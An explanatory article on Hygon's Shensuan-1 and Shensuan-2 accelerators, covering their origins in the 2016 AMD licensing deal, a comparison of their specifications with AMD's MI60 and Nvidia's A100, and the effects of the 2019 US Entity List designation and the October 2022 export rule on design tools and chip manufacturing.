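# Hygon's Shensuan-1 and Shensuan-2 accelerators: AMD origins, specifications, uses and the 2019 Entity List

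## What is a Hygon DCU, and what did AMD license?

Shensuan-1 (深算一号) and Shensuan-2 (深算二号) are the first two generations of the DCU, a line of server accelerator chips from the Chinese company Hygon. Hygon entered the processor business through a 2016 agreement with the American chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), and it also sells central processing units (CPUs) derived from AMD's. In June 2019 the United States added Hygon to its Entity List, which means that nobody may supply it with items covered by US export rules without a licence, and AMD stopped providing technical help. Most writing about the agreement concerns the CPUs, and it is harder to establish whether AMD also licensed graphics technology that a chip like the DCU could be based on.

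### What an accelerator does

A CPU runs the operating system and the user's programs. It has a modest number of large cores that quickly run varied, branching instructions. An accelerator works alongside the CPU and handles tasks that repeat the same arithmetic across large amounts of data. For example, multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications to fill a million cells, each of which can be computed independently. The CPU copies the matrices into the accelerator's memory and starts a small program there. Thousands of simple arithmetic units then compute the cells in parallel, and the CPU retrieves the result.

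DCU, short for Deep-learning Computing Unit, is Hygon's own name for a line of chips with a GPGPU architecture. Hygon's 2025 annual report, *海光信息技术股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026), defines a GPGPU as a coprocessor that uses the power of a graphics processor (GPU) for heavy calculations once done by the general-purpose processor. GPUs came to be used for this work because drawing a picture also means doing the same calculations for every pixel. Chen and Li (2024), analysts at a Chinese broker, describe the DCU as a chip with many arithmetic cores that is suited to vector and matrix calculation. In the summary of its annual report, Hygon (2026) lists big-data processing, commercial computing, and the training and running of large AI models among the line's uses.

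Speed figures for such chips mean little without the number format. FP64 stores a number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP32 gives about seven and FP16 about three. In FP16, 2,048 plus 1 rounds to 2,048 because the format cannot represent 2,049. FP64 has the same problem only from about nine quadrillion. A simulation of weather or airflow calculates each moment from the one before, often over a very large number of steps, so rounding errors can build up, and scientists often need FP64 to keep them small. AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Neural networks tolerate less precision because training changes their weights by small and noisy amounts anyway, and a 16-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 64-bit one and needs much smaller circuits to multiply. A designer with a fixed area of silicon has to divide it among the formats, so a chip that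 does well at simulation may do poorly at AI training, or the reverse.

### Hygon and its owners

Hygon began on 24 October 2014 as Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), the name most early reports use. Its largest shareholder is Sugon (中科曙光), a Chinese supercomputer maker. According to Hygon's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2022), published when it joined the Shanghai stock exchange that August, Sugon held 32.10% before the share sale and 27.96% after it. Investment companies owned by the city of Chengdu came second, with 19.53% before the sale, and had held more than Sugon for most of 2018. Hygon says that nobody controls it. Sugon had nominated one of its eleven directors.

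The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, is linked to several of these holdings. In its 2022 reply to the stock exchange's second round of questions, *关于海光信息技术股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的第二轮审核问询函之回复报告*, Hygon explained that the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology controls Sugon through an asset-management company. The Academy's own holding company had a separate, small stake in Hygon. Hygon argued that the two do not act together. AnandTech's *China Calling*, a report on the 2016 deal, oversimplified these links by calling THATIC "an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences".

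It also reported that at the end of 2021, 59 employees, or 5.16% of the workforce, had come from the Academy, the institute or their affiliates, including 29 from Sugon. The tie is closer than this count suggests, since three of the seven people Hygon named as core technical staff had held research or engineering posts at Sugon.

Sugon still held 27.96% of Hygon in the first quarter of 2025, according to the broker's report *算力领跑，国产之光* (2025). That June, the two companies proposed a merger in which Hygon would absorb Sugon through an exchange of shares, as set out in Hygon's *海光信息技术股份有限公司换股吸收合并曙光信息产业股份有限公司并募集配套资金暨关联交易预案* (2025). They called off the merger in December.

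### The 2016 agreement

AMD announced the agreement in April 2016. According to DV Hardware, AMD would license "high-performance processor and SoC technology" for $293 million, with payment depending on milestones, and would later collect royalties on sales. An SoC, or system on a chip, combines processor cores with the memory controllers and connections around them. AnandTech reported that AMD would contribute substantial engineering help and designs for SoCs and for x86, the instruction set that Intel's and AMD's CPUs share. THATIC would provide the money and the remaining technical resources.

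The partners set up two companies in Chengdu. The ownership shares, sales arrangements and licence fees below come from Hygon's reply to the exchange.

| | Haiguang Microelectronics | Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design (Haiguang IC) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's share | 51% | 30% |
| Hygon's share | 49% | 70% |
| Work | Holds the licensed technology and has the chips made | Designs the products and sells them |
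| Customers | Haiguang IC only | Server makers and other buyers |
| Share of AMD's licence fees | $71 million | $309 million |

Haiguang Microelectronics ordered chips from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms, and sold them to Haiguang IC, which sold finished processors in China. Hygon described Haiguang Microelectronics as a production centre that did no outside business and got all its money from Hygon. AMD owned most of Haiguang Microelectronics, which held AMD's technology, while Hygon owned most of Haiguang IC, which was meant to earn the profit.

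Accounts differ on why the partners chose such a roundabout arrangement. One explanation is that AMD and Intel have a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's patents, and AMD was not free to hand those rights to an outsider. If the x86 designs stayed in a company that AMD majority-owned, AMD could argue that it had not passed the rights on. DV Hardware noted at the time that AMD believed the venture complied with the cross-licence. AMD's critics said the aim was to get round American export rules, which is compatible with the first explanation.

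Hygon told the exchange that AMD stood to gain a one-off fee for the designs, a royalty set as a percentage of sales, and its 30% share of Haiguang IC's profits. AMD's portion of the two companies' combined results was a loss of 54 million yuan in 2019, a loss of 44 million in 2020 and a profit of 226 million in 2021. Neither company had paid out anything by the end of 2021.

Haiguang IC has since become far more profitable. Huatai Securities (2025) put the profit belonging to minority owners in Hygon's group at 439 million yuan for the third quarter of 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier, and attributed the rise mainly to Haiguang IC. The broker did not name those owners, but if AMD has kept its 30%, it has a large claim on that profit.

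### The argument over what AMD gave away

On 27 June 2019, days after the Entity List decision, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into the deal, O'Keeffe and Spegele's *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the ‘Keys to the Kingdom’*. It reported that the agreement had helped rescue a struggling AMD and had alarmed American national-security officials, who wanted to hold back Chinese supercomputing. According to Engadget's *AMD denies improperly sharing CPU tech with China* (2019), the Journal's sources said AMD had built a "complex structure" of two joint ventures to bypass US rules, despite concerns at the Commerce and Defense Departments.

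According to CDRinfo's summary of the investigation, the first CPU, code-named Dhyana, resembled AMD's EPYC server chips but lacked their American encryption technology. The venture's US managers told staff that it was a commercial product for customers such as Baidu and Tencent. But Sugon told Chinese state media that x86 technology could help China try to build the first exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second.

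AMD answered the same day, accusing the Journal of "several factual errors and omissions" in a statement that Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* (2019) printed in full. Slashdot's *AMD Cites 'Factual Errors', 'Omissions' in Critical Report on Its China Venture* quoted AMD's general counsel, Harry Wolin, as writing that the company had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments from 2015 onwards. AMD maintained that no agency had objected. Fortune (2019) reported that AMD also said the Commerce Department had approved the technology for sharing and that the venture did not involve AMD's high-performance chips. The Journal stood by its story.

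AMD's claim about high-performance chips is hard to reconcile with its 2016 announcement, which offered "high-performance" technology. AMD may have meant that better chips were already on sale in China, but Fortune's paraphrase leaves this unclear. AMD has a stronger case on procedure, because its critics objected to the deal's design and did not show that AMD had hidden it from the government. TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019) placed the transfer in a legal grey area that US controls did not usually cover until June 2019.

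Some people in the industry thought the alarm was overdone. One insider argued in TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019) that AMD had done nothing unusual, that China still depended on American chips about as much as before, and that companies had misled the Journal by presenting imports as a domestic breakthrough.

Hygon's later account of its first CPU weakens that argument. The company told the exchange that it had used AMD's technology to take its engineers through every stage of designing a server processor, and that they had replaced some of the licensed circuit blocks and changed source code. Hygon was seeking a listing, so it had reason to overstate its engineers' work, and the first product was still close to AMD's. But Hygon said the project was meant to build a design team as well as a chip, and that team could continue working after AMD left.

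### What the licence covers

Most descriptions of the licence concern x86 CPUs, as did the argument in 2019. At the Computex trade show that year, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the licence covered a single generation of technology, the original Zen CPU design, and would not extend to Zen 2. Zhongtai Securities (2024) still described Hygon's joint venture as holding a Zen 1 licence. AMD's reports to investors are less specific. Its *10-K* for 2017 mentions expected licence fees and royalties from the venture, and in another filing AMD tied the royalties to products developed from the "licensed IP".

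In its 2022 listing document, Hygon said that its technology came from AMD's licence, which it described more broadly as covering "high-end processor" technology (高端处理器). Hygon uses the same phrase for its whole business, including both CPUs and DCUs, so the phrase could include GPU designs, but it does not establish that AMD licensed any.

Hygon's reply to the exchange, which had asked how the two joint ventures divided their income, does mention GPUs. Hygon said the ventures split gross profit in the ratio 1 to 4.35, in line with the "CPU and GPU licence fees" (CPU及GPU授权费) that each bore under the agreement with AMD. Those fees are the $71 million and $309 million in the table. Hygon was answering an accounting question and had little to gain by overstating what it had bought, so the remark is good evidence that the licence included GPU technology of some kind.

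According to the same answer, the joint ventures handled DCUs the same way as CPUs, except for the price. When DCU sales began in the second half of 2021, Haiguang Microelectronics sold the chips to Haiguang IC. DCUs earned a lower margin, so to keep the profit split at the agreed ratio, Haiguang Microelectronics received about 65% of Haiguang IC's revenue from them, compared with 30 to 40% before DCU sales began.

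Hygon did not say which GPU designs it had paid for or how the fees were divided between CPU and GPU technology. It also did not say whether AMD provided a complete graphics chip, selected circuit blocks or only the right to use certain patents. Su's limit of one generation does not clarify this, because she was speaking of Zen, AMD's CPU design. The fees total $380 million, $87 million more than AMD announced in 2016. Technology added to the licence after the announcement would explain the difference, but Hygon gave no reason for it alongside the figures. The product itself suggests that the GPU design also came from AMD. Chen and Li note, for instance, that the DCU is compatible with ROCm, AMD's software for its own GPUs.

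Under a cross-licence in the agreement, AMD can also use intellectual property that Hygon derives from AMD's technology. Hygon called this normal practice in chip design and thought AMD very unlikely to use the rights, since the two companies' designs had already diverged, but it conceded that sharing makes trade secrets harder to keep. If the DCU is based on AMD's GPU designs, the cross-licence would also cover Hygon's improvements to it.

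Hygon's own right to the technology is less secure than if it had bought it. In its listing document, Hygon warns investors that it could lose the use of the licensed technology if the joint ventures could not keep operating. Hygon's *2025年度环境、社会和公司治理(ESG)报告* (2026) still listed both joint ventures among the group's companies.

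## What are Shensuan-1 and Shensuan-2, and how close are they to AMD's GPUs?

Shensuan-1's specifications are very close to those of the Instinct MI60, a data-centre GPU that AMD announced in November 2018. The two chips have the same number of arithmetic cores, amount of memory and memory speed. Hygon has published much less about Shensuan-2, which came out in 2023, so its relation to AMD's designs is harder to judge.

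### When the chips appeared

Shensuan-1 took about three years to go from the start of design to its first customer. *国产CPU领军企业，DCU卡位算力芯片千亿蓝海* (方, 2025) dates the start of design to 2018, when AMD was still helping Hygon. Sales began in the second half of 2021. According to the product table in Hygon's reply to the stock exchange, the company had no DCU revenue in 2019 or 2020 and 239 million yuan in 2021, about 10% of its total revenue that year. All of the DCU revenue came from the 8100 series.

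Large-scale sales followed almost at once. In its listing document, Hygon attributed its first annual profit, in 2021, to fast-growing demand and large-scale sales of the DCU. Customers had probably been testing the chip for some months by then. Hygon had sent server makers samples of its first two CPU generations two to ten months before selling them the chips.

Hygon says it began work on Shensuan-2 in January 2020, about half a year after AMD's help stopped. At the end of August 2023, a broker said in a note on Hygon's half-year results that the chip was about to be released. In October, writing about the third-quarter results, the same broker said the chip had been released between July and September and was already in commercial use.

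It is less clear when Shensuan-2 began to sell in volume. *2023 年年报点评* (熊, 2024) reports that DCU sales grew quickly in 2023 because Chinese companies were building AI models and the United States was restricting exports of AI chips to China. That growth covers the whole DCU line, and Shensuan-2 was available for only the last few months of the year, so much of the increase may have come from Shensuan-1.

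Shensuan-3 was still in development in May 2024, according to the broker's report *国产 CPU+DCU龙头，AI算力国产化势不可逆* (2024). By December 2025 it was on the market, and 方 reported that Hygon was developing a fourth generation.

### Shensuan-1 beside the MI60

The Shensuan-1 specification in circulation comes from the prospectus for Hygon's 2022 share sale. For the MI60, the number of compute units and the memory size below come from AMD's *GPU hardware specifications* (2026), and AMD gave the other figures when it launched the chip. A compute unit is a block of 64 simple arithmetic circuits that share a scheduler and a small local memory. Chip makers call each of these circuits a core, although it does far less than a CPU core.

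| | Shensuan-1 | AMD MI60 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm | 7 nm |
| Compute units | 60 to 64, depending on model | 64 |
| Cores | Up to 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Highest clock speed | 1.7 GHz (1.5 GHz for FP64) | 1.8 GHz |
| Memory | 32 GB of HBM2 | 32 GB of HBM2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,024 GB/s | 1,024 GB/s |
| Connection to the CPU | PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes |
| Links to other accelerators | Two, 184 GB/s in total | Two, about 200 GB/s in total |
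| Power | Up to 350 W | 300 W |

HBM2 is a generation of high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Both accelerators have 4,096 data lines to this memory, each carrying two billion bits a second, for a total of 1,024 gigabytes a second. Other companies used the same memory at the time, so this match is weak evidence by itself.

Hygon's range of 60 to 64 compute units is a more telling similarity. AMD's table lists 64 for the MI60 and 60 for the MI50, a cut-down version of the MI60. Chip makers often sell cut-down versions so that they can use chips with small defects.

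The links between accelerators also resemble AMD's. Hygon's specification lists them as xGMI, AMD's engineering name for the connections it markets as Infinity Fabric. AMD later rated the three links on its next data-centre GPU, the MI100, at 276 GB/s in total, or 92 GB/s each. Two links at that rate give 184 GB/s, the figure Hygon quotes.

The MI100 is a poor match for Shensuan-1. It has 120 compute units, nearly twice as many as Shensuan-1, and a second set of registers for matrix calculations that the MI60 lacks. AMD announced the MI100 in November 2020, well after it had stopped giving Hygon technical help.

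Hygon has also said that it paid AMD licence fees for GPU technology, so Shensuan-1 is most likely based on the design of the MI60. It is less clear how much Hygon changed. Its chip runs at a slightly lower clock speed than the MI60 but has a higher power limit. This could mean that engineers redid part of the physical layout, or simply that Hygon set a more generous limit so that more of its chips would pass inspection.

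Timing small test programs is a better way to test how similar a DCU is to AMD's GPUs than comparing specification sheets. A programmer can use such tests to measure, for example, the size of the second-level cache and the number of threads that run as a group, which AMD lists as 4 MiB and 64 for the MI60. If a DCU matched the MI60 in many of these tests, coincidence would be a less likely explanation than if only the number of cores matched.

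### What the software shows

Hygon's software for the DCU is the DCU Toolkit (DTK). In its 2024 annual report (海光信息, *2024 年年度报告*), Hygon describes DTK as self-developed and says it greatly reduces the work of moving existing programs to the DCU. Hygon also credits its participation in open-source projects with making the DCU compatible with the main GPGPU development platforms.

DTK includes a programming environment compatible with HIP, part of AMD's ROCm software. HIP closely imitates CUDA, the system for programming Nvidia's GPUs. For instance, the command that reserves GPU memory is `cudaMalloc` in CUDA and `hipMalloc` in HIP. Much of the work of converting a CUDA program to HIP is changing names, and AMD provides tools that do this automatically. Hygon usually describes the DCU as working with a "CUDA-like" environment, which fits HIP well. *深耕 x86 服务器 CPU，推出 DCU 塑造未来成长动力* (鄢, 刘 and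 colleagues, 2022) repeats this description.

Compatibility with HIP does not prove that the hardware came from AMD. HIP programs can also run on Nvidia's GPUs, because HIP can pass them to Nvidia's compiler. A company with an entirely original chip could support HIP by writing a compiler for that chip.

AMD publishes most of ROCm as open source, which anyone may modify and redistribute, so Hygon could have built DTK from it without a hardware licence. Hygon could still call DTK self-developed if its engineers had added enough of their own work. DTK very probably does descend from ROCm, since Hygon would otherwise have had to recreate a large set of compilers and mathematical libraries that were available for free.

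Compiled programs offer a stricter test. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and AMD gives each group of compatible chips a target name. The MI60 and MI50 share the target gfx906, while the MI100 is gfx908. If a program compiled for gfx906 ran unchanged on Shensuan-1, the chip would have to share an instruction set with the MI60 and MI50. Together with the specifications, that would leave little doubt about where the design came from. Hygon describes DTK's compatibility only in general terms, which doesn't establish whether the instruction sets match.

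Even if the Shensuan chips share an instruction set with AMD's GPUs, their circuits could be different. AMD and Intel CPUs both run x86 programs, but their circuits are quite different.

### Checking the peak speed

The specification can be checked against ORISE, a Chinese supercomputer that uses DCUs. It is usually described as having 7,086 nodes with four DCUs each, and a peak FP64 speed of about 200 petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second.

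- 7,086 nodes × 4 = 28,344 DCUs
- 200,000 teraflops ÷ 28,344 = about 7.1 teraflops for each DCU

The same figure should follow from the design of the chip. In each clock cycle, a core can multiply two FP32 numbers and add the result to a third, which counts as two calculations. The MI60 handles FP64 at half the speed of FP32. If Shensuan-1 does too, its peak is:

- 4,096 cores × 2 calculations × 1.7 billion cycles a second = 13.9 teraflops in FP32
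- 13.9 ÷ 2 = about 7.0 teraflops in FP64

The two results agree to within about 1%. A closer match would mean little, because the total for ORISE is a round number and may include a small contribution from its CPUs.

The usual figure for ORISE seems to be based on a clock speed of 1.7 GHz throughout, but Hygon's specification gives 1.5 GHz for FP64. At that speed, each chip would reach 6.1 teraflops and the whole machine about 174 petaflops. At the MI60's 1.8 GHz, the machine would reach 209 petaflops.

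The calculation supports the core count and the half-speed FP64, assuming ORISE uses the same design as the chip Hygon sells. It is little evidence of how fast the chip is in use, because a peak speed assumes every core is busy in every cycle, and real programs spend much of their time waiting for data.

### Is it 40% of an Nvidia A100?

*国产 CPU+DCU龙头，AI算力国产化势不可逆* puts the expected performance of Shensuan-1 at over 40% of that of the A100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2020. The claim is hard to assess because it doesn't specify a number format. The table below compares peak speeds in teraflops, using Nvidia's published figures for the A100 and the calculation above for Shensuan-1. The FP16 figure assumes that Shensuan-1, like the MI60, runs FP16 at twice the speed of FP32.

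| Format | Shensuan-1 | A100 | Shensuan-1 as a share of the A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary cores | 7.0 | 9.7 | 72% |
| FP64, A100 using matrix units | 7.0 | 19.5 | 36% |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 13.9 | 19.5 | 71% |
| FP16, ordinary cores | 27.9 | 78 | 36% |
| FP16, A100 using matrix units | 27.9 | 312 | 9% |

The 40% figure is too low for many scientific simulations. It is far too high for training AI models because the A100 has special circuits for the 16-bit matrix multiplication that training relies on.

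Nvidia calls these matrix units tensor cores. An ordinary core fetches its numbers, does one multiplication and addition, and stores the result. A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers as a whole. Multiplying two blocks of four rows and four columns takes 64 multiplications. Ordinary cores would need to fetch two numbers for each, or 128, but the blocks contain only 32 numbers. A matrix unit reads each number once and uses it four times. This saves time and energy on moving data, and the designer can fit many more multipliers into the same area.

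In FP16, each of the A100's main processing blocks can do 1,024 multiply-add operations per cycle with its matrix units. A compute unit in the MI60 can do 128, by packing two 16-bit numbers into the space of one 32-bit number. The A100 also has 108 of these blocks to the MI60's 64, though they run at a lower clock speed, so its peak FP16 throughput is about eleven times higher. The gap with Shensuan-1 would be smaller if that chip had matrix units, but its close match to the MI60 suggests that it does not.

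The 40% figure could still be fair for some AI work. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip has to read almost all of the model's weights from memory for each new word or part of a word, but does only a few calculations with each weight, so memory bandwidth sets the speed. Shensuan-1 has about half the bandwidth of the 80 GB A100, so it might well reach 40% of the A100's speed on a model that fits in 32 GB.

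鄢 and colleagues gave an even more favorable assessment in 2022, writing that the measured performance of some Hygon DCUs had come fairly close to that of the products leading foreign companies were selling at the time. The peak figures make this plausible for FP64 and FP32, but it is very unlikely for AI training.

### What is known about Shensuan-2

Most of what Hygon discloses about its accelerators applies to the whole DCU line. According to its 2024 report, DCUs support FP64, FP32, FP16 and integer calculations and have high-bandwidth memory in the same package. The report's product description does not list Shensuan-2's core count, clock speed or memory size.

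The best-known figure for Shensuan-2 is a performance gain of more than 100% over Shensuan-1. The broker's October 2023 note on Hygon's results gives this figure without naming a number format or test program. If peak performance doubled in every format, Shensuan-2 would reach about 14 teraflops in FP64, more than the A100's ordinary cores, and about 56 teraflops in FP16, 18% of the A100's peak with its matrix units.

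If Hygon added matrix units, Shensuan-2's performance probably did not double uniformly across all number formats. When AMD added them to the MI100, peak FP16 speed rose about sixfold over the MI60, from 29.5 to 184.6 teraflops, while FP64 rose only from 7.4 to 11.5. The "more than 100%" figure could be an average over several kinds of work, or a cautious minimum. Doubling Shensuan-1's specifications therefore gives only an estimate for Shensuan-2, which is least reliable for AI.

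Shensuan-2 is also less closely linked to AMD. Hygon started the project after AMD had stopped helping. Building on the existing design would have been natural, so Shensuan-2 may well keep much of Shensuan-1's structure and instruction set. Unlike Shensuan-1, however, it has no public specification detailed enough to compare with an AMD chip's.

Users' measurements could fill part of this gap, but they are hard to assign to a generation because people who publish results usually give a card's name or just write "DCU", while Hygon's filings use series numbers. The product table in Hygon's reply to the exchange identifies Shensuan-1 with the 8100 series, and the 2024 report places the models of every generation in the 8000 series. The second digit in Hygon's CPU names gives the generation, so the 7100 is first-generation and the 7200 second-generation. Shensuan-2 would be the 8200 series if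 Hygon's accelerators follow the same pattern.

Sellers and users generally treat the Z100 card as Shensuan-1 and the K100 as Shensuan-2. This is probably right, but Hygon's product table and its description of the DCU line do not use the card names. A card's name also may not identify its exact specification. AMD sells the MI50 with either 16 or 32 GB of memory, and Hygon's first generation also includes models with different numbers of compute units. The K100 is especially easy to confuse with the K100 AI, a separate card with different speeds. A test result for one does not show how the other, or Shensuan-2 as a whole, performs.

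## What did the 2019 Entity List designation change?

The listing cut Hygon off from AMD's engineers and made American design software harder to get. Hygon kept the technology AMD had already handed over, and for the next three years a foreign factory could often still make its chips legally. A US rule of October 2022 restricted that foreign manufacturing far more than the listing had.

### The notice and its reasons

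The US Commerce Department announced the designation on Friday 21 June 2019, and it took effect on Monday 24 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's legal notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), names five Chinese organisations: Sugon, Hygon, Hygon's two joint ventures with AMD, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. Hygon appears in it as "Higon", with THATIC as an alias.

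The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave supercomputing as its reason. It described Sugon, the Wuxi institute and the National University of Defense Technology as the three organisations leading China's work on exascale machines. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users of its computers, and the Wuxi institute belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army. The university had been on the list since 2015 for using American processors in supercomputers that the bureau believed supported nuclear-weapons simulation. The bureau said the university had kept buying under another name, which the notice added to its entry.

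The bureau argued that Hygon and the joint ventures posed a "significant risk" because Sugon was Hygon's "majority owner". It made no accusation about Hygon's own conduct. Sugon was in fact Hygon's largest shareholder but not its majority owner. It held 36.44% from December 2018 to January 2020, according to the shareholding table in Hygon's listing document.

The mistake probably made little difference, since the legal test is risk and does not require majority ownership. The bureau could also have cited Hygon's sales. In 2019, 87% of its revenue came from related parties, a group that includes Sugon, so much of what Hygon made was likely to end up in Sugon's computers.

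The licence requirement applies to suppliers in any country. The bureau reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", so it will normally refuse them. Goods already on their way on 24 June could still be delivered. A committee drawn from several government departments adds names to the list by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

### The end of AMD's help

AMD spokesman Drew Prairie said the company would comply and was working out what to do about the joint ventures, according to *U.S. adds AMD partner and other Chinese tech companies to export blacklist*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. AMD's shares fell 3% that day. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Anand Srinivasan expected Sugon to suffer and thought the Chinese business was profitable for AMD but too small to matter much.

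The five listed organisations included Haiguang Microelectronics, so AMD now needed a licence to send technology to a company it majority-owned.

A listing doesn't forbid all business, however. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US-EU Export Controls and Sanctions Alert* (2019) contrasts it with Treasury sanctions, which block all dealings with their targets. Under the Entity List, a supplier could still collect payment for what it had already delivered, but it could not send replacement parts covered by the rules or provide services that amounted to exporting controlled technology. An AMD engineer could break the rules just by explaining an unpublished detail of a chip to colleagues in Chengdu.

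Hygon says in its share listing document that AMD stopped providing technical services after the 2019 Entity List designation, and that it developed its later products and technology itself. It also says that it had kept to the terms of the licence and that nothing had so far restricted its use of AMD's processor technology.

It is harder to tell how much the designation hurt Shensuan-1. Design work had started in 2018, and the chip's close match to the MI60 suggests that Hygon already had the main parts of the design by June 2019. Its engineers would still have had to fit the circuits to a factory's process, check them, and find the causes of faults in the first samples. The MI60's designers would have been very useful for this work, but Hygon had to do without them.

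### Design software

A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. Engineers describe in code what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a network of logic gates, places the gates on the silicon and routes the wires between them. Other EDA programs check that signals arrive on time and that the layout follows the rules of the foundry that will make the chip. At 7 nm these rules are very detailed, and a foundry approves particular versions of particular tools for each process. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for advanced tools, and all three do much of their development in the United States.

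Hygon told investors in August 2022 that it had not finished renewing its licences with some EDA suppliers, and that it would have to pay to switch if the existing licences expired and it could no longer use the software. The wording implies that at least some licences were still running three years after the listing. EDA contracts often last about three years, so one signed shortly before June 2019 would have been due to expire around then. Hygon did not name the suppliers or say whether they had refused to renew.

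An American supplier would also need a licence to send Hygon updates to its chip-design tools. Suppliers update these tools constantly to keep up with new manufacturing processes, so a company could finish a 7 nm design with old tools and then find them inadequate for the next process.

Hygon also reported "some effect" (一定影响) on its purchases of IP, the ready-made circuit blocks, such as memory controllers, that chip designers buy from specialists. In its 2025 annual report, Hygon describes in-house designs for memory controllers and PCIe connections. These could replace blocks it used to buy, though large chip companies often design such parts themselves even when they can buy them.

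### Why a foreign foundry could still make the chips

The Entity List applies only to items "subject to" US export rules. These include everything in the United States, even foreign goods that are there temporarily. In 2019, a product made elsewhere was generally not subject to the rules if controlled American content made up 25% of its value or less, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Under that test, a foreign-made board worth $1,000 could go to Hygon without a licence if it contained no more than $250 of controlled American parts.

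Only American parts that would themselves need a licence for export to China counted towards the 25%. The firm noted that many foreign products could therefore still be shipped to the listed companies, even some with a lot of American content.

This left Hygon considerable room to have chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. The factory would certainly use American machines, but their value did not count because the machines do not become part of the chip. A foundry could still turn Hygon away because of the legal risk or to avoid trouble with the US government.

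Hygon lists tape-out (流片) among the activities that the Entity List designation affected to some extent. Tape-out means sending a finished design to a foundry for a first batch of chips. The company did not say whether a foundry had refused an order, delayed one or asked for more paperwork. Hygon was selling Shensuan-1 in volume by the second half of 2021, so it had found a foundry willing to make the chip.

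### The October 2022 rule

Two months after Hygon listed on the stock exchange, the Commerce Department changed its test for which foreign-made goods fall under US export controls. It applied stricter rules to 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including Hygon, Sugon and both AMD joint ventures. Most of the 28 were connected with supercomputing or AI.

For these 28, the tools used to make a product matter as well as its contents. A supplier that knows a foreign-made chip is for one of the 28 needs a licence if certain American software or technology was used to produce it, or if the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. This is known as a foreign direct product rule, and the department had used a similar one against the telecoms company Huawei in 2020. Because every advanced foundry relies on American equipment, the rule largely closed the gap left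 by the 25% test.

In January 2025 the department also required foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company provides evidence that it is not. This makes it harder to order chips through a little-known intermediary.

The October 2022 rule also covers a Chinese foundry that uses American machines, because US rules apply to deliveries within China as well as to exports. But American officials have little chance of inspecting a delivery from a factory in Shanghai to a customer in Chengdu, so the rule is hard to enforce there.

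Hygon issued its warnings about the listing's effect on its EDA tools and first production runs before this change, so the warnings describe the earlier, less strict rules.

### Supply since the rule

Hygon has continued to warn that suppliers of wafers, packaging, circuit blocks and EDA tools might stop working with it because of geopolitics or the Entity List, and that replacing them would be expensive. Its 2024 annual report, issued under its Chinese name 海光信息, and its 2025 report give this warning in almost the same words. Neither report describes a supplier that has left.

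Hygon's accounts give a better idea of how it has responded. The figures below cover CPUs and DCUs together. Months of stock are year-end inventory divided by that year's average monthly cost of sales.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors sold for every 100 made | 153 | 75 | 99 |
| Inventory at year end (million yuan) | 1,074 | 5,425 | 6,406 |
| Months of sales this would cover | 5 | 20 | 13 |
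| Paid to suppliers in advance, at year end (million yuan) | 2,388 | 1,240 | 2,885 |

In 2023, the first full year under the stricter rule, Hygon sold about 50% more processors than it made, so it must have been drawing down its stock of finished chips. At the end of that year, it had paid suppliers 2.4 billion yuan for goods they had not yet delivered. Many of those goods arrived in 2024, when inventory grew fivefold. Hygon said it built up stock to meet rising demand and to keep its supply chain stable.

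Hygon appears to have had trouble getting chips in 2023, then found a new supply and stockpiled in case it lost that too. The accounts don't prove this. Hygon may instead have produced too much in 2022 and sold the surplus the following year. It also had reason to hold more stock in 2024 to meet demand, because customers' advance payments rose from under 3 million yuan to 903 million.

Hygon's advance payments to suppliers more than doubled again in 2025. The company attributed this to longer waits for materials and more "strategic" stockpiling (战略备货). It also reported higher material prices and a shortage of packaging capacity, and its gross margin fell by about six percentage points to 57.8%. These pressures also affected other chip companies that year, so the Entity List cannot explain all of them.

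### Who made Shensuan-1 and Shensuan-2?

Hygon does not name the foundry for either chip in its listing document or in the supplier sections of its annual reports. It says only that it designs the chips and pays other companies to make and package them. The tables of its five largest suppliers list ranks and amounts but not names.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the MI60 for AMD, most likely made Shensuan-1 as well. Each foundry's 7 nm process has its own layout rules and library of basic circuits, so moving a design from one foundry to another means redoing much of the physical work. Hygon therefore had a strong reason to stay with the process AMD's design was made for. Before October 2022, the law did not clearly prohibit TSMC from making the chip.

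One of the few alternatives was Samsung, which also offered a 7 nm process and can't be ruled out. SMIC, China's leading foundry, is much less likely. The earliest 7 nm chip that outside analysts have traced to SMIC is a small bitcoin-mining chip that began shipping in mid-2021, around the time Hygon started selling a far larger and more complicated processor.

Shensuan-2's manufacture is harder to explain. Hygon released the chip less than a year after the October 2022 rule, so the rule came late in its development. TSMC could have made the first samples, and perhaps a stockpile, before the rule applied. After that, TSMC would have needed a licence, which the bureau would probably have refused.

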